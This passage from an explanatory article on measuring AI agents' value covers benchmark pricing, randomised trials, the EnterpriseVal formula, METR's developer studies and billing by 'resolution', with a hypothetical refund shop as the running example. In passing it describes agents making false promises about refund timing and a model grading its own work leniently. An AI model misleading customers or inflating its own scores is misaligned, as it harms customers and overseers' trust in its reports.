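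Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, give partial credit instead. Their benchmark has 94 tasks from seven companies, such as screening job applications, choosing components for an order and writing investment research. The companies helped to write the grading rules and kept some of the vagueness of real requests. The researchers price each task at what it would cost to have a person do it:

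value = hourly wage × 1.3 × hours.

The factor of 1.3 covers benefits such as health insurance and paid leave in the United States. For each type of work, the calculation multiplies the total value by the agent's average score. The table shows it for the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with wages at the low end of the range.

| Type of work | Hours | Value of all tasks | Agent's score | Value credited to agent |
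|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 946 | $61,200 | 71.0% | $43,400 |
| Finance and investment | 803 | $49,600 | 70.4% | $34,900 |
| Procurement and operations | 236 | $20,400 | 83.4% | $17,000 |
| Technology research | 242 | $14,600 | 75.8% | $11,100 |
| Healthcare | 154 | $6,700 | 50.1% | $3,400 |
| Human resources | 39 | $1,800 | 35.9% | $600 |
| Total | 2,420 | $154,300 | | $110,400 |

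With wages at the high end, the total credited to the agent is about $165,000. Software and finance make up 72% of the value, so an agent can score lower on average but be credited with more money. Opus 4.6 in OpenAI's Codex harness averaged 53.5 points and was credited with $86,000 to $129,000. Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code averaged 50.8 points but was credited with $89,000 to $133,000 because it was better at software and finance.

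The dollar figures depend on several assumptions. A language model first estimated the hours, and experts then multiplied them by correction factors from 0.33 to 1.54. The experts cut the software hours from 2,458 to 946, partly because a programmer could reuse code between tasks. Without the corrections, the 94 tasks would have been worth $217,000 to $326,000 instead of $154,000 to $231,000. Changing the allowance for benefits moves the total by only about 9%.

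The scores are also uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 judged much of the open-ended work, including its own. It agreed more often with a lenient human expert (89.7% of the points checked) than with a strict one (85.0%), so its grading may have been slightly generous.

The most questionable assumption is that value rises in proportion to the score. Suppose a refund takes an employee six minutes at $30 an hour. Under the formula, that work is worth $3.90. An agent that scores 80% because it does everything except send the money would be credited with $3.12, but the customer still has no refund and an employee must finish the case. Lu and colleagues found similar failures in their own tasks, such as sound analyses in a format the company's next process couldn't read. If a report that earns 64% of the points has to be rewritten, the agent has saved very little.

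Partial credit makes more sense when the parts of a task are useful separately. An agent that correctly extracts 80 of 100 figures from annual reports may save someone time if they can tell which 20 are wrong.

Even a perfect score only shows that the agent replaced work of a certain price. If an investment report would take $3,000 of an analyst's time, the formula gives $3,000 whether the report prevents a million-dollar mistake or nobody reads it.

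### Do the tasks resemble people's work?

A price attached to a task doesn't show that the task is common. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to types of work and to skills. In a check of 90 matches, it agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

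The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They cover little other office work, even though people do most of it on computers.

| Type of work | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues suspect this is because researchers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, while a manager's decision to move two people to another team may take a year to judge. The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many tasks involve finding information or working with computers, but few involve dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

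GDPval covers a wider range of work than most benchmarks. Its public tasks span 11 of the database's 23 job families, compared with 3 for SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues found 5 in the Remote Labor Index, but they could examine only nine of its projects because the organisers keep most of them private. The full index probably covers more.

But a job family counts as covered if a single task belongs to it, so GDPval could cover legal work without testing most of what lawyers do. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on conversations between people, confidential personal data or a company's own software. A high win rate is therefore evidence about the self-contained part of an occupation. For a support employee, GDPval would not test calming an angry customer or persuading the warehouse to look for a lost parcel.

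A shop choosing a refund agent can test it on a random sample of last month's cases, which is simpler than finding a representative benchmark. The shop can remove the names and have its support manager judge the agent's replies alongside those of employees. If one in five of last month's cases involved a call to the warehouse, about one in five in the sample would too.

### What reviewers' reasons explain

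A reviewer can explain why they rejected the work. Without that explanation, a rejection is no more helpful to a developer than a failed outcome check. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted experts' explanations and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions.

More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers told the model to convert its work to images and check them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

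Evaluators' reasons are less useful to a developer when the fault could have arisen in several places. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and damaged or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a developer would have to read the trajectory to find out why.

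A support manager who reviews only the refund agent's finished work would miss a skipped identity check, as would an LLM judge that sees only the reply. She could catch the false promise of a two-day refund only by comparing the reply with the refund policy.

### Reviewing time, use and demand

An acceptance rate doesn't include the time spent reviewing the work. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a GDPval deliverable, compared with 404 minutes to do the task themselves, so the time an agent saves depends on how much checking its work needs. If a person can process a refund in six minutes, even a two-minute review would take up a third of the time the agent was meant to save.

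People may also accept work and then not use it. A maintainer can approve a correct patch for a feature that hardly anyone needs, and a manager can accept a market report that arrives after the decision it was meant to inform. Benchmark judges see the work only once and don't find out whether anyone used it.

An acceptance rate also does not measure demand. Most of the Remote Labor Index's projects with known dates are from the five years before its release, and their prices reflect what clients wanted then. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that as AI use grew, clients hiring freelancers were asking for new combinations of skills and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects. If clients start making simple logos themselves, an agent that can complete every logo project in the index will still get credit for work that fewer people are paying for.

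## Measuring the effect on the organisation

Acceptance rates and prices estimate what an agent's work might be worth. To measure business impact, a company has to find out what changed because it used the agent. For staff time, the impact is

impact = time staff spent with the agent − time they would have spent without it,

for the same cases over the same months. The company can observe only the first quantity. The second is the *counterfactual*, and methods of measuring impact differ mainly in how they estimate it.

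### Before-and-after comparisons and randomised trials

The simplest method compares results before and after the agent was introduced, and assumes that nothing else would have changed. Suppose the refund shop's employees spent an average of 6.0 minutes on each refund in December. The shop introduced the agent in January, and by February the average was 4.5 minutes. The agent may have saved 1.5 minutes per refund, but in December people also return unwanted gifts without having the order number, and those refunds take longer.

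A comparison group can help to separate the two. If the same company has a second shop without the agent, and the average there fell from 6.2 to 5.4 minutes, the season probably accounts for about 0.8 minutes. The estimated effect of the agent is then

(4.5 − 6.0) − (5.4 − 6.2) = −0.7 minutes,

less than half the original figure. This method, *difference-in-differences*, works only if both shops would have changed by the same amount without the agent.

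In a *randomised trial*, customers are randomly assigned to get the agent or not. With enough customers, the two groups are similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so the group without the agent shows what would have happened to the other group without it. An A/B test is also a randomised trial, but if it compares two versions of the agent, it measures the value of the change, not the value of having an agent.

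Even in a randomised trial, the shop should compare everyone it assigned to each group, including customers whose cases the agent passed to an employee. Otherwise it would compare the agent's easiest cases with the employees' full workload. The groups can also affect each other. If the agent frees employees to answer the other group faster, both groups benefit and the trial underestimates the agent's value.

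### EnterpriseVal's value formula

A company that has estimated the time saved and the errors made can convert them into money. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, propose a formula for the annual value of an AI system, as part of a framework for deciding whether to deploy one. In simplified notation, it is

V = N·c·Δt + Q + A − N·m − I − N·c·r − W − N·e·L.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
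| N | Number of cases a year |
| c | Cost of an employee's time, including benefits |
| Δt | Time saved per case, defined as manual time minus review time |
| Q | Value of better results |
| A | Losses avoided |
| m | Cost of running the model on one case |
| I | One year's share of the cost of integrating the system |
| r | Time an employee spends reviewing one case |
| W | Cost of redoing bad work |
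| e | Probability that a case contains an error the reviewer misses |
| L | Average loss from such an error |

The probability e is approximately h(1 − ρ), where h is the system's error rate and ρ is the *reviewer catch rate*, the share of errors that reviewers find. A company that shortens its reviews saves time but probably also lowers ρ, which raises e.

As printed, however, the formula subtracts review time twice, because Δt is already the manual time minus r and N·c·r subtracts r again. The corrected formula drops the N·c·r term, which agrees with Ali and colleagues' own advice to measure time savings net of review.

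Ali and colleagues define the error rate h as the share of a document's sentences that make a claim the permitted sources don't support, but N counts whole tasks. The best model in their test on credit memos had a rate of 1.6%. If errors are independent, a 40-sentence memo has a 48% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.984^40). Putting 1.6% into the formula would therefore greatly underestimate how many memos contain an error. The refund shop should instead use the share of cases with a serious error.

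### A worked example

Suppose the shop handles 50,000 refunds a year. An employee costs $40 an hour and takes six minutes to process a refund. The agent now does this work, and an employee reviews each case before the shop pays out any money. Running the agent costs $0.20 per case, and integration costs $30,000 a year.

The agent makes a serious error in 5% of cases, which is 2,500 errors a year. If the reviewer catches the error, an employee spends six minutes redoing the case. Otherwise, the error costs the shop $100. The shop also avoids 200 mistakes a year that employees used to make, which cost $100 each, and this adds $20,000 a year to the agent's value. The table shows three kinds of review.

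| | 90 seconds, catches 80% | 45 seconds, catches 60% | 90 seconds, catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, net of review | $150,000 | $175,000 | $150,000 |
| Employees' errors avoided | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Running the agent | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Integration | −$30,000 | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Redoing caught errors | −$8,000 | −$6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Loss from missed errors | −$50,000 | −$100,000 | −$150,000 |
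| Annual value | $72,000 | $49,000 | −$24,000 |

With 90-second reviews, the agent pays for itself only if reviewers catch more than half of its errors. Halving the review time saves $25,000 in wages but leaves the shop $23,000 worse off. The uncorrected formula would have subtracted another $50,000 for review in the first column, giving a value of $22,000.

A company can measure the catch rate by planting errors in the work and counting how many its reviewers find. Ali and colleagues call this rate the least-studied quantity in the literature. They suspect that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent drafts with citations, and that the rate falls further as errors become rarer, but they haven't tested either idea.

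The first row also depends on how the shop uses the time it saves. It saves 3,750 hours a year, about the work of two employees. Those hours are worth $150,000 only if the shop spends less on wages or gives the employees equally valuable work.

### The bank's procedure-rewriting pilot

Ali and colleagues tried their framework at a large bank. In one pilot, an AI system rewrote ten frequently used procedures, such as the bank's rules on dormant accounts, into a standard format. The people responsible for the procedures estimated that rewriting one by hand would take 27.4 hours on average. They estimated that a document rewritten by the second version of the system needed another 2.9 hours of work before publication.

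For the seven of the ten documents that have results from the second version, the estimates fell from 25.0 to 2.9 hours, a saving of 88%. The two averages give almost the same saving, 89%, although they cover different documents. The three documents missing from the second version's results were all among those with the highest manual estimates.

A more important problem is that nobody timed the work. Every manual estimate was 17, 25 or 33 hours, which suggests the owners chose from a few rough categories. Nobody checked whether the rewritten procedures were accurate, either. Ali and colleagues point out that a procedure that silently drops a regulatory step would have negative value. The bank may also never have paid people to rewrite these documents, in which case the alternative was an old procedure in an untidy format, not 25 hours of work.

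Improvements between versions of the system are more credible because the same rough method produced both estimates. The first version left an average of 10.4 hours of work on the seven documents, and the second left less work on every one.

### METR's trials with software developers

Randomised trials avoid relying on people's estimates, which can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that the programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

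That result comes from early-2025 tools and is weak evidence about current ones. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

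METR considers the follow-up estimates unreliable and believes the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. One developer completed none of their assigned no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

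Recruiting a comparison group becomes harder the more useful people find a tool, so a company has the best chance of running a clean trial before its employees get used to the agent.

Time saved can also overstate value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it without AI. These are self-reports, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) concludes from METR's work that benchmark ability, time saved on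 tasks and value to an organisation need separate measurements.

### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra work reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-users would have been less reliable, because many of the non-users may use AI privately.

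The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

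Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If code X and human effort H have equal weight, output at one stage is

Y = [½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3).

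Starting from X = H = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26% unless people also put in more effort.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, so some may have adopted it just as they started a large project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because one with ten new features counts the same as one with a single correction.

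The study also looked for effects on users in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps increased overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, where the results could differ.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

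In June 2025, the technology chief of a business-software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

This before-and-after figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, he and his colleagues used a form of difference-in-differences. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among users and non-users alike. Some of it may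 also have come from AI, for example through automated code review, so the total effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09 times.

Even the lower figure is uncertain because the developers weren't randomly assigned. When He and colleagues modelled the gain from adoption as a single step instead of one that grows with use, their estimates ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

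A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting one change into several. The records show no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. He and colleagues note that none of this shows what the extra code was worth to the company.

### Expected and realised gains in other work

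Lobentanzer's review covers medicine and customer support as well as software. Several of its examples concern AI scribes, which listen to a doctor's appointment and draft the notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX, saved an average of five minutes per appointment. A study that compared DAX users with similar colleagues found that documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, while work outside office hours increased. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the advertised saving may include more than documentation.

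A randomised trial with 238 doctors found no statistically significant time saving from the AI scribe DAX, while a competing scribe, Nabla, reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5%. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of appointments, which reduced the average effect. Like METR's programmers, doctors were poor judges of how much time they saved. In another study, 86.5% of 252 doctors thought they were spending less time on notes, but they had not saved measurably more time than the others.

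The review also includes a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained most, and the most experienced sometimes did slightly worse work with it. A company whose support staff are mostly highly experienced shouldn't expect the average gain.

The review discusses selected studies, so it can't show how often companies expect too much. Most of the tools it covers help a person with one task, while a refund agent would handle the whole case.

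### How the "95% of pilots" figure came about

People often cite a much bleaker result, that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) from MIT's NANDA project. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects in the first half of 2025. Their main chart shows what share of organisations reached each stage.

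| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% is every organisation outside the bottom-right cell, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. The chart implies that one in four of the organisations that did pilot one succeeded (5/20), compared with about four in five of those that piloted a general-purpose chatbot.

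"Successfully implemented" means that users or executives said the tool had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. An appendix instead defines it as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance indicators. Neither definition requires a comparison with what would have happened without the tool. Challapally and colleagues describe the figures as only "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be too short to judge a complex system.

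The report's summary makes stronger claims than the chart does. It says in one place that 95% of organisations get "zero return", and in another that 5% of pilots extract "millions in value". The claim changed again as others repeated it. Estrada (2025), writing in Fortune, reported that about 5% of pilots achieve rapid revenue acceleration and gave the number of interviews as 150. Ali and colleagues describe the report as a study of roughly 300 deployments.

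The report is reasonable evidence that many companies had trouble getting specialised AI tools past the pilot stage in early 2025. It doesn't show that 95% of pilots had no effect, and it predates today's agents. A company can also benefit from an agent without being able to measure the benefit.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the refund agent resolves 80% of cases and the shop wants to test a version that might resolve 82%. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (its *significance level*). To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

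n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases, where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. For 80% and 82%, n is about 6,000. The shop would need 12,000 cases in total, or about three months of its refunds.

Money is much harder to measure. Most refund cases cost the shop a few dollars, but a few cost hundreds because of fraud or a lost customer. If the standard deviation is s and the shop wants to detect a difference of d per case, each group needs about

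n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

cases. With a standard deviation of $50 and a difference of $0.20, that is about 980,000 per group. At 50,000 refunds a year, the test would take 39 years. A saving of $0.20 per case is worth $10,000 a year, so the shop could easily have a worthwhile improvement that it can never confirm in its accounts.

The shop can reduce the noise by adjusting for things it knows in advance, such as the price of the order. If price explains half the variation in cost, adjusting for it halves the required number of cases to 490,000 per group. Measuring something less variable can reduce the number far more. If staff time per case has a standard deviation of four minutes, about 1,000 cases per group are enough to detect a saving of half a minute, worth $0.33. But a test of staff time would miss an increase in fraud.

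Partial use makes the agent's effect harder to detect. If the agent handles only a third of the cases assigned to it and has no effect on the others, the average effect shrinks to a third and the test needs nine times as many cases.

### Short tests and unpaid reviewers

More data doesn't help if the measure leaves out part of the effect. A four-week test would show the refund shop the staff time it saved, but not the customers who buy their next kettle elsewhere months later. In a study by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. They caution that this measure misses other defects and code that becomes harder to maintain.

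Short tests can also underestimate a gain. At He and colleagues' company, a developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use. A one-month trial would have missed most of the benefit.

Some extra work falls on people whose time the measure doesn't count. At the same company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the company relied increasingly on automated review. The official measure, merged pull requests, didn't capture these changes in reviewing. In a survey of 239 people, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

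### What counts as a resolution

Customers can also lose out in ways that are hard to see, especially when a company pays its supplier for each case the agent "resolves". Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped. It also counts an "assumed resolution" when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution under an earlier version of these terms.

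A customer who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. Suppose the refund shop tests two versions of its agent, and version B makes it harder to reach an employee. The table shows what happens to 100 customers with each version.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | 30 | 30 |
| Leaves with the problem solved | 40 | 40 |
| Leaves with the problem unsolved | 5 | 15 |
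| Asks for an employee | 25 | 15 |
| Billed resolutions | 75 | 85 |
| Problems the agent solved | 70 | 70 |

Version B has a higher resolution rate even though it solves no more problems and leaves ten more customers without help. Based on that rate, the shop would choose version B even after a perfectly randomised test, and would pay more for it.

The details of the contract also matter. Intercom now bills for "outcomes", which can include a procedure that ends with its agent, Fin, handing the customer to an employee. In a user-forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the company corrected an earlier statement that a conversation wouldn't count as resolved if an employee replied after Fin. Such a conversation can still count if the customer didn't ask for further help.

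SparrowDesk, another supplier, waits 24 hours before it counts a resolution. It would count the conversation about the cracked kettle as resolved, because the customer believed the promise of a refund within two days and didn't write again until day three. Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer later reopens the same conversation, according to a forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). That check may miss a customer who telephones instead.

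The shop can keep its own count alongside the supplier's. It could link all of a customer's messages and calls about an order for 30 days after the first contact and record the minutes employees spend on them. It could also ask a random sample of the customers who left silently whether they got their money.

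## Choosing and combining the layers

The shop could tell from its count of repeat contacts whether customers got what they needed, but not what to fix if they didn't. Evaluators often expect that, at every layer, the more closely a score measures value, the harder it is to use it to find the cause of a failure.

### When the trade-off holds

Part of the claim follows from how the layers are defined, because an outer score depends on more causes than an inner one does. A pass-or-fail result can split the possible causes into at most two groups, so if exactly one of six causes is to blame, a developer needs at least three results to be sure of finding it.

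But developers usually have more than the score, and how much more depends on what the team records. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave models 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated shop for computer parts. An LLM judge graded whether each task was done correctly, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40%. That figure gives a developer nothing to repair. However, the researchers had recorded every run, and the failures turned out to be quite different from one another:

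- GPT-4o entered "high" as a support ticket's status instead of its priority.
- Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and concluded that the shop didn't sell those graphics cards.
- GPT-5 didn't recognise a refund request as a return, although the customer had mentioned that the package had arrived.

A developer might fix these problems with a clearer tool description, a second search after an empty result and a stronger model. The score came from an outer layer, but the logs made it possible to find the causes. Anthropic similarly says that A/B tests give little indication of why a metric moved unless the team can review the transcripts thoroughly. However, logs of the agent's run would not show that a bank had held up the payment.

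An inner score can also be hard to act on. Suppose the refund agent's model swaps digits in 3% of test messages. The developer knows which part failed, but not whether the cause is the prompt, the format of the order numbers or the model. As with Gemma-3 12B's function calls, a different prompt may be enough to fix the problem, in which case replacing the model would be unnecessary.

### Two versions of the refund agent

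Suppose the shop has two versions of its refund agent and has tested both at every layer. All the figures are invented.

| Layer | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Policy search finds the right passage (200 questions) | 96% | 91% |
| Step | Agent chooses the recorded action (500 situations) | 94% | 90% |
| Trajectory | Run breaks no rule and contains no false promise (500 runs) | 88% | 97% |
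| Outcome | Database is correct at the end (same 500 runs) | 93% | 92% |
| Business impact | Staff time per case over 30 days (2,000 customers each) | 2.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

It would be a mistake to release version 1 on the basis of its better results in three of the five rows or its higher average over the four percentages (92.75% against 92.5%).

The one-point gap in outcomes has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the two versions are effectively tied. The gap in step scores is probably real, but the developer reads the disagreements and finds that in most of them Version 2 asked the customer a sensible question and the recorded employee didn't. Version 2's search really is worse, but this does little damage because the agent usually searches again when the first passage doesn't answer the question.

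The nine-point gap in trajectories is far too large to be due to chance. Nearly all of Version 1's faulty runs contain a false promise about when the money will arrive. These promises also explain the last row, because the customers who receive them write again. If staff time has a standard deviation of four minutes per case, the 95% confidence interval for the half-minute saving is about 0.25 to 0.75 minutes.

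The shop should release Version 2 after changing how it handles refunds. In four of its 15 faulty runs, Version 2 paid the refund before the identity check, compared with two runs for Version 1. These numbers are too small to rank the versions, but the error is serious enough to fix. Before the A/B test, which involves real customers, a developer should change the refund tool so that it can't pay until the check has succeeded. The shop should then repair the search. Version 1's search is the obvious replacement, but the shop has to test it in Version 2, because improving one component doesn't always improve the whole agent.

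Real comparisons produce similar conflicts. Salman and colleagues tested two complete agents on 100 prompts. OpenClaw completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, a gap that chance could explain. On 23 prompts measured in more detail, OpenClaw typically took three times as long and used 19 times as much memory at its peak. When results and resource use were counted together, NanoBot did better on 18 of the 23, but on ten of those 18 both agents failed and NanoBot led only because it used fewer resources.

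### Testing whether one layer predicts the next

Version 1's search score was accurate, but it was a bad guide to which version to release. An inner layer's score should count in a release decision only if past changes in it have coincided with changes in the next layer out.

It makes sense to start with the next layer because the data are easier to get. The shop could run forty variants of its agent through simulated refunds in a week and compare their search scores with their outcomes, but it may have only a few A/B tests to learn from. The links don't automatically join up, though. Suppose search scores have a correlation of 0.7 with correct refunds, and correct refunds have a correlation of 0.7 with staff time saved. The correlation between search scores and staff time saved can then be anywhere in the range

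0.7 × 0.7 ± √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)],

which runs from −0.02 to 1. It is 0.49 if search affects staff time only through correct refunds. The shop should therefore check the whole chain occasionally, not just each link.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging agent leaderboards by *predictive validity*, the correlation between agents' ranks on a benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. They suggest three tests, from easiest to hardest:

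- Hold back a random part of the benchmark and see whether the ranking stays the same.
- Rank the agents on some kinds of task, such as repairing chillers, and test them on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the tasks without changing what they ask for, or add irrelevant details.

Patel and colleagues would consider their worry about leaderboards unfounded if the rank correlation reached 0.85 on two of the three. Their best evidence so far comes from a 149-team competition with public and hidden tasks. In the planning track, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

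Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is untested, and they have no data linking rankings to results in real use. All three tests compare one set of benchmark tasks with another, so even a benchmark that passed them might not predict business impact.

### Learning from past releases

A company can test that last link with its own past releases. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, describes a method, which for the refund shop would work like this:

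1. Collect past changes to the agent that went through both an offline evaluation and an A/B test.
2. For each change, record how much the evaluation score moved and how much the customer result moved, such as the share of cases resolved without another contact within seven days.
3. Estimate how closely the two movements are related, after subtracting the noise in each.
4. For a new change, use that relationship to calculate the chance that it makes customers worse off. Then release it, drop it or run an A/B test.

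Testing whether an LLM judge agrees with people about individual answers is the usual check, but it can't replace this. A judge may identify good replies perfectly even if improving them doesn't affect repeat contacts.

Noise can hide a useful relationship between evaluation scores and customer results. In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, true changes in the evaluation score explain 60% of the variation in true customer results. Noise in the evaluation multiplies that figure by 0.8 and noise in the A/B tests multiplies it by 0.5, so the raw data show only 24%.

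Even with the true relationship, the company can decide only 20% of changes without an A/B test if it accepts at most a 10% chance of being wrong. It can release a change that raises the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop one that lowers it by at least 3.02.

A biased judge can make the worse of two versions score higher. Suppose a new version raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but the judge approves 87% of the new version's good replies and 90% of the old version's. If it also approves 5% of bad replies from both, the measured change is −0.25 points instead of +2. Testing more cases reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias.

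Once a company starts releasing changes without A/B tests, it stops collecting the data that would show whether the relationship still holds. Schultzberg recommends sending a random sample of those changes to an A/B test anyway.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compares an offline score with A/B tests at Meta. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, applied it to different assistants' replies, and used past experiments to convert its scores into predicted changes in engagement. Without changing the method, they tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The converted score had an F1 of 81.1% and never predicted a change in the wrong direction, while the raw score had an F1 of 34.3% and was wrong about the direction 31 times.

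The result shows how much calibrating an inner score against an outer layer can improve it. But engagement isn't the same as value, since the kettle customer who wrote again on day three would have counted as engaged.

The relationship between offline scores and A/B results can also change. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports one association that changed sign between two phases of development. A small company has the further problem of few releases to estimate the correlation from. With ten releases and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89.

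### Averages and thresholds

When a team has several scores, it can combine them into a weighted average or require each one to pass a threshold. An average lets a strong score make up for a weak one. With equal weights, an agent that scores 100% on three measures and 60% on identity checks has the same average as one that scores 90% on all four.

For this reason, Ali and colleagues use thresholds to decide whether a bank may rely on a system. In EnterpriseVal, each metric has a minimum and a stricter target, which the business and risk departments agree before they see any results. The decision uses the cautious end of each metric's confidence interval:

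- *Reject* if any metric misses its minimum.
- *Conditional* if all metrics meet their minimums but at least one misses its target. The bank may then use the system with extra review or for fewer purposes.
- *Scale* if every metric meets its target.

A weighted average is only for ranking systems. Before averaging, Ali and colleagues rescale each result so that the minimum becomes 0 and the target becomes 1, and they cap the rescaled score at 3. They tried this on two models that drafted sections of credit memos, which banks use to decide on loans. Three of the six metrics distinguished the models.

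| Metric | Minimum | Target | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 | Gemini, rescaled | Llama, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that the text actually uses | 65% | 70% | 88% | 76% | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Unsupported sentences (lower is better) | 10% | 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1.68 | 1.36 |
| Breaches of credit policy that a checking step caught | 75% | 80% | 80% | 95% | 1.00 | 3.00 |

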